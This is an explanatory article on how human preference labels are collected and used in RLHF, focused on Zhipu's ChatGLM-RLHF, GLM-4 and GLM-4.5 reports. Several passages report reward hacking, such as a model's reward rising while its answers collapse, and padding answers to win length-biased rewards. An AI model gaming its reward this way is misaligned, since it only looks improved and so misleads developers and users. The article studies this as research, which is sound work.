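# Human Preference Annotation in the Qwen, DeepSeek, InternLM and ChatGLM Reports

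## How preference labels are collected and what a report can disclose

Preference annotation means comparing a language model's answers to the same request and recording which one is better. Developers train chat models on these records because recognising a good answer is much easier than writing one, and defining "good" in a formula is harder still. The procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), although some of the feedback now comes from other models.

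Four Chinese developers have published technical reports describing how they trained their chat models. Zhipu AI, a Beijing company with roots in Tsinghua University, develops the ChatGLM and GLM models with researchers at the university. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, leads the InternLM series. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing group, makes the Qwen models. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund, makes the models that carry its name. The four differ widely in how much they disclose about the people who compared model responses, and their disclosures are hard to interpret without knowing which stages of training can use human judgements.

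### From one prompt to a trained model

Much of the later literature builds on the procedure that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They used it at OpenAI to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. One of their example prompts is a request for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career. Before anyone compares answers to it, the developer further trains a model that has learned to predict text, using example prompts with good responses. This stage is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Human annotators wrote the responses to the roughly 13,000 training prompts in InstructGPT's SFT data.

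The fine-tuned model then answers the career prompt several times, and its responses differ because it picks each word partly at random. Suppose response A gives five concrete ideas and response B gives four vague ones. An annotator compares them using a written guideline and marks A as better. The prompt, the two responses and the annotator's mark make up a preference pair.

A pair contains an order but no score, and reinforcement learning needs scores. The developer therefore trains a reward model, commonly a copy of the fine-tuned model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It makes the chance that an annotator picks one response over another depend only on the gap between their scores. With $r_w$ for the score of the preferred response and $r_l$ for the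 score of the rejected one,

$$P(w \text{ preferred to } l) = \sigma(r_w - r_l) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_w - r_l)}}$$

Training looks for the scores that make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the standard pairwise loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

If the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1, the gap of 1 implies a 73% chance that an annotator prefers A. If the annotator did choose A, the loss is 0.31. Equal scores imply a 50% chance and a loss of 0.69. If the scores are reversed, the annotator's choice has an implied chance of only 27%, and the loss rises to 1.31. Training corrects the scores in proportion to the probability given to the rejected answer: 0.73 in the reversed case, 0.27 at a gap of 1, and about 0.05 at a gap of 3. Pairs that the reward model already separates widely in the right order therefore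 barely change it. Scores of 12 and 11 would produce the same loss as 2 and 1, so the scores have no natural zero. Ouyang and colleagues set one by shifting the scores until the human-written demonstrations averaged 0.

Preference labels are noisy. InstructGPT's training annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. The team also split the annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of annotators in their training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of annotators in the left-out group with 69.6% accuracy.

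In the last stage, the chat model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. InstructGPT's final stage used 31,000 prompts and no human labels, so annotators influenced it only through the reward model.

### Where the labels enter PPO, DPO and GRPO

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the method behind InstructGPT, trains the chat model on responses it has just generated, not on preference pairs. The reward model scores each response, and another network, the value model, estimates the expected score. The update makes a response more likely if its score is above the estimate and less likely if it is below. A penalty keeps the chat model close to its fine-tuned starting point, because a reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data. Without the penalty, the chat model can drift into reward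 hacking, where its scores rise through a shortcut but its answers don't improve.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model and trains the chat model directly on the preference labels. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the chat model's own probabilities can replace the reward. Each score becomes $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training gives a response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a frozen reference model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the two models close. The pairwise loss is otherwise unchanged. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a model that has doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of the rejected one, relative to the reference, has an implied score gap of 0.14, or a 53% chance of matching the annotator.

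DeepSeek's *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Like PPO, GRPO trains on fresh responses, but it removes the value model, which is typically about as large as the chat model. The chat model answers each prompt several times (64 in the DeepSeekMath training), and the group's average score serves as the expected score. Each response's advantage is its score minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Four responses with scores of 3, 1, 1 and −1 get advantages of about 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The calculation is the same whether the scores come from a reward model fitted to human comparisons or from an automatic check of the answer, so naming GRPO as the training method does not disclose who or what did the labelling.

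### Choosing, ranking and scoring

*Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes pairwise comparison as one of the simplest and most common ways to collect human preferences. For Llama 2, Meta's annotators each wrote a prompt, read two responses from different model variants and had to choose one. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *LLAMA 2*, preferred this format mainly because it let them gather a wider variety of prompts. Annotators also rated how much better the chosen response was, on four levels from "significantly better" to "negligibly better/unsure". This rating set a margin in the reward model's loss, which is subtracted from the gap between the two responses' scores. A margin of 1 raises the loss for a gap of 1 from 0.31 to 0.69, the same as for equal scores with no margin, so the reward model has to push the scores further apart.

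In ranking, annotators order several responses to the same prompt from best to worst. InstructGPT's annotators ranked between four and nine responses at a time, a method the team introduced to speed up collection. In scoring, annotators rate each response separately. *From Instructions to Intrinsic Human Values* (2023), a survey of alignment goals, gives the example of OpenAssistant Conversations, a dataset in which crowdworkers rated the quality of individual responses. A developer can turn scores into pairs by treating the higher-scored response as preferred, and can keep the difference as a margin, as in *UltraFeedback* (2023), a dataset of model-generated scores. Unlike comparisons, scores depend on how strict the annotator is, so a strict annotator's 3 may mean the same as a generous annotator's 4. If two responses get the same score, there is also no preference to train on.

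The number of pairs obtained from reading the same responses depends on the annotation format. If an annotator ranks four responses to a prompt in the order A, B, C, D, the ranking implies six pairs: A beats B, C and D; B beats C and D; and C beats D. In general, ranking $K$ responses gives up to $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, and fewer if the guideline allows ties.

| Format | Work on one prompt | Human judgements | Preference pairs |
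|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing | Pick the better of two responses | 1 choice | 1 |
| Ranking | Put four responses in order | 1 ordering | Up to 6 |
| Scoring | Score four responses separately | 4 scores | Up to 6 |

Prompts, judgements and pairs are different units, and their counts can differ widely. InstructGPT's reward-model data covered 33,000 training prompts, which would make 198,000 pairs at four responses each and almost 1.2 million at nine. Pairs from the same ranking are also not independent evidence. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they instead kept the pairs from each prompt together and averaged their losses. A developer may also discard most of the possible pairs. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes a simple recipe for scored data that pairs the top response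 to each prompt with one lower-scored response picked at random. This leaves one pair per prompt, however many responses the annotator scored.

### Who labelled, under what guideline, and how much

A technical report on a chat model can disclose who labelled the responses, what guideline they applied, and how much they labelled. It may describe each specifically, in general terms, or not at all.

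The InstructGPT paper reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, after a screening test for sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups and skill at spotting harmful output. A developer that mentions only "professional annotators" discloses much less. Who the annotators are matters because the reward model learns their preferences. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure fitted the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their annotators and researchers, and not to any broader notion of human values. Their data was also more than 96% English. Meta's team found that fine-tuning data from different annotation platforms and vendors could lead to markedly different model performance. That finding concerned written responses, but the source of the annotations probably affects comparisons too.

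A specific description of the annotation guideline gives the criteria themselves, or enough of them for an outsider to apply. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early experiment with the method, the researchers sent the data company Scale written instructions and about 100 example comparisons. A statement such as "Annotators judged helpfulness and safety" is too general to settle hard cases. Touvron and colleagues pointed out that detailed bomb-making instructions may be helpful to the person who asked but are plainly unsafe, so Meta wrote separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety. OpenAI handled the same conflict by having annotators put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so the same two responses could get opposite labels at the two stages.

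Annotators disagree even when they share a guideline. In the 2019 experiment, the researchers, who had designed the task, agreed with one another on only about 60% of comparisons among four responses, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

A specific answer about volume needs a number and a unit, such as the 1,418,091 binary comparisons that Meta reported for Llama 2. "A large-scale preference dataset" is a general answer, and a count of "samples" is in effect general too, because a sample could be a prompt, a response or a pair. Each of the three answers can be specific or general independently of the others. For example, a developer can report the exact number of comparisons without identifying the people who made them.

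### Preference data without human labels, and silence about annotators

The pairwise loss requires a label marking the preferred response. The calculation is the same however that label was chosen, and there are at least two ways to choose it without an annotator.

A developer can collect preference labels from a language model by giving it a guideline, a prompt and two responses and asking it to choose between them. The model's choice is called an AI label. Lambert puts the cost of one human preference label at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and that of an AI label at less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little systematic bias, while AI labels are consistent but have biases that can spread through the whole dataset. Developers also mix the two. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes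 an early case from 2022 in which a model provided the harmlessness labels and people provided the helpfulness labels.

The other way to label preferences is with an automatic check. For a mathematics problem, a response with the correct final answer can be labelled as preferred and one with a wrong answer as rejected. *DeepSeekMath* used correctness judgements of this kind to train the reward model in its reinforcement-learning comparisons.

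The terms "preference data", "reward model" and even "RLHF" do not establish that people labelled anything, and neither do statements about human preferences. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that reinforcement learning aligned the model "more closely with human preferences", but this describes a result of training and does not say where the labels came from.

It is also unsafe to infer that a developer collected no human preference data because its report mentions none. Lambert counts the collection of this data among the most opaque parts of RLHF and observes that companies often regard the data as a substantial competitive advantage, which gives them a commercial reason to leave it out. Data vendors' default contract terms also often forbid buyers to release the data.

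A developer can also train on human comparisons without hiring annotators. Llama 2's reward models were trained partly on public preference datasets from other groups, and smaller teams often use an existing reward model. A report that doesn't mention annotators is therefore weak evidence that no human labels were used, and equally weak evidence that the developer hired annotators without saying so. Where a report doesn't answer one of the three questions, the only safe entry is "not disclosed".

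## ChatGLM-RLHF: 221,866 human comparisons and how they were used

In April 2024, Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University published *ChatGLM-RLHF* (Hou, Niu and colleagues, 2024), a paper devoted to preference training. It describes how the team collected human comparisons, fitted a reward model to them and used it to train the models behind ChatGLM, a free chat service, with a focus on Chinese. The experiments cover models with 6 billion (6B) and 32 billion (32B) parameters. The method follows InstructGPT's outline, but the paper also describes the problems the team ran into between the labels and the finished model, and the fix they chose for each.

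### Which prompts the annotators judged

The team first collected prompts "based on the demands of real-world application scenarios", which could mean users' own messages or prompts written to resemble them. They drew up a taxonomy of the intentions behind prompts and made sure that every category had enough prompts, but they don't publish the categories or the number of prompts.

A quality classifier then scored each prompt on intention (clear, ambiguous or totally unclear), semantics (clear, guessable or totally incomprehensible) and answerability (answerable or beyond a model's capabilities). A request for a three-day itinerary in Beijing on a budget of under 5,000 passes on all three. A statement that a gentleman attended a meeting in formal attire fails on intention, "Christmas, Reindeer, Christmas Tree" fails on semantics, and a request for tomorrow's winning lottery number fails on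 answerability. ChatGLM-RLHF used the prompts that passed to train both the reward model and the chat model. Rule-based filters also removed uninformative prompts, such as very short ones.

This spares annotators from choosing between two answers to a meaningless prompt, where the label would be close to arbitrary. But it probably has a drawback, because people also ask chat services about things no model can know, and a good response says so. If the classifier removes such prompts, the reward model is trained on few human comparisons in which "nobody knows" beats a confident guess. PPO can't fill this gap, because its prompts went through the same filter.

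### One prompt, two responses, one preference

Each annotator saw one prompt with two responses and chose the better one. The guideline, as Hou and colleagues summarise it, asked annotators to consider helpfulness and safety. A helpful response meets every requirement in the prompt, gives accurate and valuable information, and is logically consistent. It must also be fluent, so grammatical errors and unexpected mixing of languages, such as English words in a Chinese answer, count against it. For safety, annotators checked for harmful or toxic content and for anything that might provoke controversy. The paper's introduction describes essentially the same requirements but counts fluency as a third criterion.

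The annotator formed a single preference about overall quality from these considerations. Unlike OpenAI, Hou and colleagues give no rule for a pair in which the more helpful response is also the less safe one, and they call the overall judgement "inherently subjective". Two annotators could both follow the criteria and still prefer different responses in such a pair. The reward model's training data also doesn't show why a response lost. A refusal to help with something dangerous and a clear explanation of a tax form might both win their comparisons, and the data would record the two wins identically. The team write that they used only the preference annotations to train the reward model, which leaves open whether annotators also recorded separate judgements of helpfulness and safety. Later GLM reports describe more scoring dimensions.

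ChatGLM-RLHF gives two accounts of where the responses came from. In the introduction, annotators choose between two outputs of "our SFT model". In the section on data collection, the team use "various chat models and sampling strategies" to make the responses more diverse. This difference affects the range of responses that the reward model can score reliably. Pairs from the SFT model alone would closely match the responses that PPO starts from, but would include few responses much better or worse than that model's usual output. Using several models would widen the range. The team don't name the "various chat models", which may have been different versions of ChatGLM.

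After annotation, the team removed cyclic and tied preferences. A cycle arises when annotators prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of scores can satisfy all three choices, so the best a reward model can do is give the three responses equal scores. A tie has no winner to train on. Removing both leaves cleaner labels but also removes some of the cases that people found hardest to decide. Because a cycle can appear only if annotators made more than one comparison for the same prompt, the dataset probably contains fewer distinct prompts than comparisons. Hou and colleagues mention the filter only in the introduction and don't say how many labels it removed.

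ChatGLM-RLHF reports 221,866 comparisons for training the reward model. The dialogues averaged 2.4 turns, with 314.1 tokens of earlier conversation, 104.1 tokens in the prompt and 267.7 tokens in each response (a token is a word or a piece of one). The history, prompt and two responses total about 954 tokens of reading per comparison, or roughly 212 million for the whole dataset. The dataset has a little under a sixth as many comparisons as Meta reported for Llama 2. It is unclear whether the team counted the comparisons before or after balancing the data for length.

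### Balancing the pairs by length

People tend to prefer longer, well-structured responses. A reward model trained on their choices can learn to reward length and overlook content, and the chat model then learns to pad its answers during PPO. Hou and colleagues tried to prevent this by balancing the comparison data before training the reward model, a method they call "Bucket-Based Length Balancing". They group the response pairs into buckets by the difference in length between the two responses. Within each bucket, they then even out the number of pairs in which the longer response won and the number in which it lost.

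An invented example shows why the buckets are necessary. Suppose a dataset has 2,000 pairs. In 1,000 of them the responses differ by fewer than 50 tokens, and the longer one won 400 times and lost 600 times. In the other 1,000 they differ by 200 to 249 tokens, and the longer one won 600 times and lost 400 times. The longer response won exactly half the time overall, but a reward model could still learn that a much longer response wins 60% of the time. Discarding 200 pairs from the larger group (wins or losses) in each bucket leaves 400 of each, so length no longer predicts the label in either bucket.

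The correction in this example discards 400 human judgements, a fifth of the data. The team note that finer buckets reduce the bias more. If they balanced by discarding pairs, which they don't specify, finer buckets would also tend to discard more labels. Some long answers win because they contain more useful information, and balancing removes that part of the signal along with the bias.

Hou and colleagues don't compare reward models trained with and without length balancing. The best available test is in an earlier paper, *A Long Way to Go* (2023). Singhal, Xu and colleagues balanced three preference datasets by length, in bins of 10 tokens, by discarding surplus pairs. They trained reward models based on Llama-7B on the data before and after balancing, then measured how often each model picked the preferred response and how strongly its scores correlated with length among responses to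 the same prompt.

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Accuracy, before and after balancing | Correlation with length, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human annotators | 61.5%, 52.6% | 0.72, −0.13 |
| Stack | Upvotes on a question-and-answer site | 70%, 61.9% | 0.55, −0.09 |
| RLCD | Automatic generation | 80%, 73.1% | 0.67, 0.62 |

Balancing removed the correlation on two datasets but barely reduced it on the third. Accuracy fell on all three, and it fell almost to chance on WebGPT, whose labels came from annotators, as ChatGLM's did. The most encouraging result came from the Stack data, where PPO with the balanced reward model gave answers averaging 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the SFT model. A panel of simulated judges preferred these answers to those from ordinary PPO 57% of the time. Singhal and colleagues traced the persistence of the bias to a small set of easy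 examples in which the longer response wins, and from which the reward model learns the most. ChatGLM's dataset is much larger than WebGPT's, which has only 19,600 examples, so balancing may have reduced accuracy less for ChatGLM.

### Giving the scores a fixed zero

Because the pairwise loss sets no zero, the scores are free to wander. Hou and colleagues saw the distribution of scores swing widely during reward-model training and added a second term to the loss:

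$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{REG}} = r_w^2 + r_l^2$$

Here $r_w$ and $r_l$ are again the scores of the preferred and rejected responses. Scores of 12 and 11 incur a penalty of 265, scores of 2 and 1 a penalty of 5, and scores of 0.5 and −0.5 a penalty of 0.5. The pairwise loss is the same for all three pairs because the scores in each differ by 1, so the extra term pulls the scores towards the pair centred on zero. It also discourages wide gaps, since a gap of 4 incurs a penalty of at least 8. The team describe the term as a zero-mean Gaussian prior on the scores. They don't report its weight relative to the pairwise loss or any results without it.

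The penalty steadies the scores but doesn't correct a mistaken preference. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested a similar, though perhaps not identical, penalty on Gemma2-2B, a small Google model. They found that it didn't prevent reward hacking, which the ChatGLM team had not claimed their penalty would do. During PPO the reward kept rising while the quality of the answers collapsed. On the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, with DeepSeek-V3 as judge, the trained model won none of its comparisons with the SFT model it started from.

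### Scoring against a reference response

Even with a fixed zero, scores for different prompts are hard to compare. Hou and colleagues found that the reward model's scores differed markedly between tasks, and between prompts within a task. They attributed this to the style and length of the responses and to how well the reward model could tell good responses from bad ones in each area. A high score may therefore reflect the kind of prompt.

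Their remedy was to generate a reference response $y_{\text{ref}}$ to each prompt $x$ before PPO began, and to reward a new response $y$ only for the amount by which it beat the reference:

$$r(x,y) = r_\phi(x,y) - r_\phi(x,y_{\text{ref}}) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

In this formula, $r_\phi$ is the reward model's score. The last term, weighted by $\beta$, is the usual PPO penalty for drift of the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, from the SFT model, $\pi_0$. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a new poem scores 3.0 against a reference poem's 2.8, while a new solution to an algebra problem scores −0.5 against the reference solution's −1.5. The poem has a much higher raw score, but subtracting the reference scores leaves 0.2 for the poem and 1.0 for the solution. The reward model learned to produce these gaps, which under the Bradley-Terry model imply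 a 55% chance that an annotator would prefer the new poem to the reference and a 73% chance for the new solution.

Subtracting these offsets beforehand makes PPO's value model easier to train, though in principle it could learn them itself. New responses resemble the references at first, so rewards start near zero, and the team found the usual reward normalisation unnecessary.

The team also ran PPO on the 32B model with and without the reference. Reward improved similarly in both runs, and they report steadier training with the reference. They also write that the run without it drifted much less from the SFT model, "as expected". Read literally, this counts against subtracting the reference, but they may have swapped the two runs, since the run with the reference would be expected to drift less. They compare only reward and drift, and the Gemma experiments show that reward can rise while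 answers get worse, so the comparison is evidence of smoother training but doesn't show how the reference affects answer quality.

*Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards* (2024) describes a similar idea from about the same time. It samples several baseline responses to each prompt from the SFT model, scores them in advance and uses their scores as a penalty in PPO. Fu and colleagues later found that subtracting a reference score gave higher win rates than leaving it out, and that a single reference per prompt was enough. However, they also passed the difference through a function that capped it between 0 and 1, a step they regard as essential and that ChatGLM's version lacks. By December 2024, Hou, Du and colleagues, a team with the same first author as ChatGLM-RLHF, were using another baseline. In *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024), they sampled several responses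 per prompt and normalised their rewards within the group, as GRPO does.

### Between the reward model and the chat model

The reward model also helped choose the prompts for the last stage. The chat model generated several responses to each prompt, and the team dropped the prompt if the reward model's scores for them varied by less than a set margin. Hou and colleagues reasoned that a prompt with near-identical responses offers little to learn from. Scores can also be close because the reward model fails to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so the filter could remove prompts where the reward model is weakest. The team does not report the number of responses or the margin.

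For the 32B model, PPO took two to three days on 8 or 16 servers with eight A100 chips each, and the team tried DPO as a simpler alternative. For DPO, Hou and colleagues used the reward model "as a discriminator" to help build pairs of responses with different scores, rather than training on the annotators' choices directly. The preferences in those pairs are at least partly AI labels, although the reward model had learned from people. The team preferred this approach because they could build more training pairs without more annotation.

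Training against the reward model also damaged some of the SFT model's abilities. When asked who it was, the SFT model answered "ChatGLM", but after RLHF it called itself "an AI assistant". It also began to produce invalid JSON, a data format meant to be read by other software. Unlike the length bias, these failures could have occurred even if the annotators' preferences were sound. ChatGLM-RLHF attributes them to differences between the data used in the two stages and to a reward model too coarse to detect such details.

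To protect these abilities, they mixed some supervised training back into RLHF. At each step the chat model also trained on a small set of prompts with human-annotated responses from specific tasks:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_r - \beta \sum_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_S} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The first term, $\mathcal{L}_r$, falls as the reward rises. The second falls as the model gives higher probability to each token of the responses in the supervised set $\mathcal{D}_S$. A missing bracket in a JSON answer might hardly change a single overall score, but next-token prediction penalises that specific error. People supplied example responses for this set instead of comparing responses, so it adds nothing to the 221,866 comparisons. The team don't report how many examples they used or how well the term restored the lost abilities.

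### How well the reward model predicted people

Hou and colleagues tested the reward models on pairs of responses with carefully checked human labels. The 6B model scored the preferred response higher in 59% of pairs and the 32B model in 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. On the training data the figures were 64% and 68%, so even there the larger model's scores conflicted with almost a third of the labels.

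ChatGLM-RLHF compares its reward model's 65% accuracy with about 64% for Llama 2's largest reward model and considers the two comparable. That is generous, because each developer used its own test set and accuracy depends heavily on how close the two responses in a test pair are. A more useful comparison would be with the rate at which ChatGLM's annotators agreed with one another, which the paper doesn't report. If that rate was near InstructGPT's 72.6%, the reward model had some room to improve, but if it was much lower, the model may have been close to the highest accuracy such labels allow.

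### What people thought of the finished model

For the human evaluation, Hou and colleagues wrote or collected 400 Chinese instructions, 50 for each of eight kinds of task. For each instruction, two evaluators compared the 32B model after PPO with the SFT model it started from. The team set a low bar for declaring a tie so that a win would mean a clear advantage.

| Task | PPO model won | Tie | SFT model won |
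|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual | 32% | 44% | 24% |
| Creative writing | 40% | 52% | 8% |
| Role-play | 42% | 42% | 16% |
| Knowledge | 36% | 50% | 14% |
| Semantic extraction | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Mathematics | 16% | 70% | 14% |
| Programming | 22% | 72% | 6% |
| Logic | 20% | 64% | 16% |
| Overall | 30% | 55% | 15% |

In their abstract, the team describe this as "15% more wins", meaning a lead of 15 percentage points. The results correspond to 119 wins, 222 ties and 59 losses, so the PPO model won two thirds of the comparisons that had a winner. A lead that size is very unlikely to be luck. Results for single tasks are less certain because each has only 50 instructions. Creative writing, at 20 wins to 4, shows a real difference, but mathematics, at 8 to 7, and logic, at 10 to 8, show no evidence of improvement. The gain in programming needs careful interpretation because those instructions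 mostly asked for practical guidance, such as how to set up Anaconda on Linux. The team say that their reward model still had trouble finding errors in code.

Every single-task percentage in the table is even. Two separate verdicts on each of 50 instructions would almost certainly have produced some odd numbers, so the team seem to have merged each pair of verdicts into one. They don't explain how they settled disagreements.

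### AlignBench scores and the length of the answers

The automatic evaluation used AlignBench, a set of 683 open-ended questions in Chinese. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 10 against a reference answer. The overall scores are most informative when read alongside each model's average response length, which Hou and colleagues report separately.

| Model | AlignBench score | Average response length in tokens |
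|---|---|---|
| 6B, SFT | 4.58 | 255.3 |
| 6B, DPO | 4.80 | 427.5 |
| 6B, PPO | 4.90 | 237.4 |
| 32B, SFT | 6.37 | 305.6 |
| 32B, DPO | 6.68 | 410.9 |
| 32B, PPO | 6.75 | 379.6 |

The best 32B model scored higher than GPT-3.5 (6.08) but lower than the June 2023 version of GPT-4 (7.53). PPO and DPO both improved on SFT at both model sizes, and PPO scored slightly higher than DPO.

Hou and colleagues conclude that their reward model suits creative writing and is weaker on mathematics and logic. The human evaluation supports this, but the AlignBench results are mixed. With PPO, the 32B model gained 0.60 points on logic and 0.47 on writing, while its mathematics score fell by 0.02. The 6B model gained 0.86 on mathematics and only 0.41 on writing, and it got worse at role-play. In a later paper, *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou and colleagues no longer relied on preferences alone for problems with a definite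 answer. They trained a single reward model on preference pairs for chat and on right-or-wrong labels for mathematics and code.

The team's statements about response length do not match their figures. They write that all the trained models gave longer responses than the SFT model, and that both DPO and PPO increased length significantly. This is true of three of the four models, but the 6B PPO model's responses became 7% shorter, falling from 255.3 to 237.4 tokens. For the 32B model, they report increases of 32.6% with DPO and 22.9% with PPO, while their token counts give 34.5% and 24.2%. Both reported percentages would fit a starting length of about 309 tokens instead of 305.6, so they may come from an earlier measurement.

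The slip obscures the fact that the 6B PPO model raised its score by 0.32 while writing less, and beat a DPO model whose responses were 80% longer, so length cannot explain its gain. This matters because GPT-4 tends to give longer answers higher scores, as the team acknowledges, which makes a rise in both length and score ambiguous. In experiments by Singhal and colleagues on the WebGPT data, PPO with a reward for length alone beat the SFT model in 56% of simulated comparisons, almost as often as PPO with a learned reward model (58%). Length could still explain part of the 32B model's gains, including those in the human evaluation, because the evaluators may have shared the preference for longer answers that the team found in its training labels.

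The lengths are also weak evidence of whether bucket balancing worked. Three of the four models gave longer responses despite it, but those responses might have been even longer without it.

### Who the annotators were

Hou and colleagues give no information about the people who made the 221,866 comparisons. The paper has no appendix, and its main text does not mention how many annotators there were, who employed them, what they earned, what training or expertise they had, or which languages they knew. They presumably read Chinese well, given the focus on it. It is also unclear whether the same people labelled the training data and evaluated the finished model. If they did, the evaluation partly measures how well the model learned its evaluators' preferences.

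ChatGLM-RLHF also omits the guideline given to annotators. It summarises helpfulness and safety specifically enough for an outsider to label an easy pair, but it doesn't reproduce the original instructions or include worked examples of labelled pairs. The team's first lesson from the project is that clear criteria and detailed "reference dimensions" make human preferences more reliable and consistent. They report no measurement to support this, such as agreement between annotators before and after the criteria were introduced.

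Outsiders cannot examine the labels to fill these gaps. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model had been released with fully open human preference data.

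## GLM-4 to GLM-5: from several scoring dimensions to mixed feedback

*ChatGLM* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) came out in June 2024, two months after *ChatGLM-RLHF*, and partly explains who labelled Zhipu's data. It describes the company's language models up to GLM-4, which Zhipu had released that January, and includes one short paragraph on annotation.

### Who supplied GLM-4's alignment data

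For the first ChatGLM models, released in March 2023, the developers annotated most of the prompt-response pairs. For later models, the team combined in-house annotation with proprietary data from third parties, under "strict quality control measures" that it doesn't describe.

This adds something to *ChatGLM-RLHF*, which gives no source for its labels, but it leaves unclear who made the comparisons. Prompt-response pairs are SFT examples, so the developers' work in 2023 was mostly not on comparisons. "Alignment data" covers both SFT examples and comparisons, so the third parties may have supplied only SFT examples while in-house annotators made every comparison, or the reverse. "In-house" could mean the developers, salaried labellers or contractors under the company's direction. Zeng and colleagues thank "all the data annotators" in their acknowledgements but don't say how many there were,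 what training they had or which outside companies took part.

The annotators scored responses on several dimensions, including safety, factuality, relevance, helpfulness and "human preferences". The last criterion is circular unless it means an overall impression. The team don't define the dimensions, give a scale or explain how to weigh one against another.

Scoring also differs from the procedure in *ChatGLM-RLHF*, whose annotators chose the better of two responses. The two accounts may still describe the same annotation work, since Zeng and colleagues cite *ChatGLM-RLHF* for their RLHF and elsewhere call harmlessness an important criterion when "comparing multiple model outputs". Perhaps annotators scored each response on every dimension and then recorded an overall preference. That would explain why *ChatGLM-RLHF* specifies that its reward model was trained only on the preference annotations.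 But the scores may equally have served another purpose, such as choosing SFT examples.

For GLM-4's safety training, a red team also continually asked the model tricky questions to provoke unsafe answers. The developers collected the harmful question-answer pairs and used human annotation to improve them. The report doesn't specify whether the developers paired the improved answers with the harmful originals as preference data or used the improved answers alone as SFT examples.

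Human comparisons were probably only part of GLM-4's preference data, and the size of that part is unknown. Zeng and colleagues write that they aligned the model with a list of techniques that includes Self-Contrast, a method they developed to avoid the expense of human preference data. In Self-Contrast, the model generates large numbers of negative samples, which are responses that training pushes it away from.

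### GLM-4.5: one reward model for human judgements, other feedback beside it

*GLM-4.5* (August 2025), by the GLM-4.5 Team at Zhipu and Tsinghua, describes a stage called general reinforcement learning that explicitly combines human feedback, model feedback and automatic rules. The stage has four parts, and the team mention human preference labels in only one.

| Part of the stage | What it trains | Where the reward comes from |
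|---|---|---|
| Holistic | Broad quality, on about 5,000 prompts | A reward model fitted to human comparisons, and model scores against rubrics |
| Instruction following | 151 minor types of constraint, in 7 major groups | Automatic rules, a trained reward model and a critique model |
| Function calling | Use of outside tools | A match with the correct call, or completion of the task |
| Pathology | Rare faults, such as mixed languages and repetition | Penalties on prompts likely to trigger the faults |

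In the holistic part, annotators compared model responses and assigned preference labels after weighing several dimensions, including instruction following, safety and factual correctness. The team don't reproduce the guideline or give a full list of dimensions, so annotators may also have considered "helpfulness" and "relevance", which GLM-4 listed. For the model feedback, the team wrote separate rubrics (lists of scoring criteria) for prompts with an objectively correct answer and prompts without one.

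The team then combined the two kinds of feedback. They describe the method only briefly, but it can change which response ranks higher. Suppose the reward model gives response A a score of 2 and response B a score of 1, while the rubric gives A 6 out of 10 and B 8. Adding the raw numbers puts B ahead, 9 to 8. Dividing the rubric scores by 10 first puts A ahead, 2.6 to 1.8. The choice of scale alone can therefore determine whether the ranking follows the human-trained score or the model's rubric score. The team report neither a formula nor weights, so although the annotators' role is clear, their influence on the final reward is unknown.

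*GLM-4.5* gives no count of comparisons, labelled responses or labelled prompts. The 5,000 prompts are for reinforcement learning, and the team balanced them across 7 broad categories, 33 narrower ones and 139 narrower still, or about 36 prompts for each of the narrowest. This figure doesn't show how much human labelling was done, because the annotators may have compared responses to other prompts when the team trained the reward model.

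Human preferences may also have influenced GLM-4.5 earlier, through the SFT data for the final model. To build that data, the team sampled responses from specialised expert models and used reward models to filter the answers to subjective questions. If those reward models were trained on annotators' comparisons, the annotators' preferences affected which answers GLM-4.5 imitated as well as which ones were later rewarded.

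The team credit mixed feedback with limiting reward hacking. In a run that trained only instruction following, the reward rose together with the score on SysBench, a separate test of whether models obey system instructions, for about 1,000 steps. This is decent evidence against hacking in that run, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of mixing, since the team report no run with a single source of feedback. They also don't say whether the reward model in this part was trained on human feedback.

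The pathology part shows a more specific limit of preference labels. *ChatGLM-RLHF* had asked its annotators to mark down unexpected mixing of languages, and Zeng and colleagues counted it among the faults that RLHF could reduce. By GLM-4.5, such faults often appeared in fewer than 1% of outputs, so an annotator would have to read more than 100 responses, on average, to find one. The team instead gathered prompts likely to provoke the faults and penalised the faults directly.

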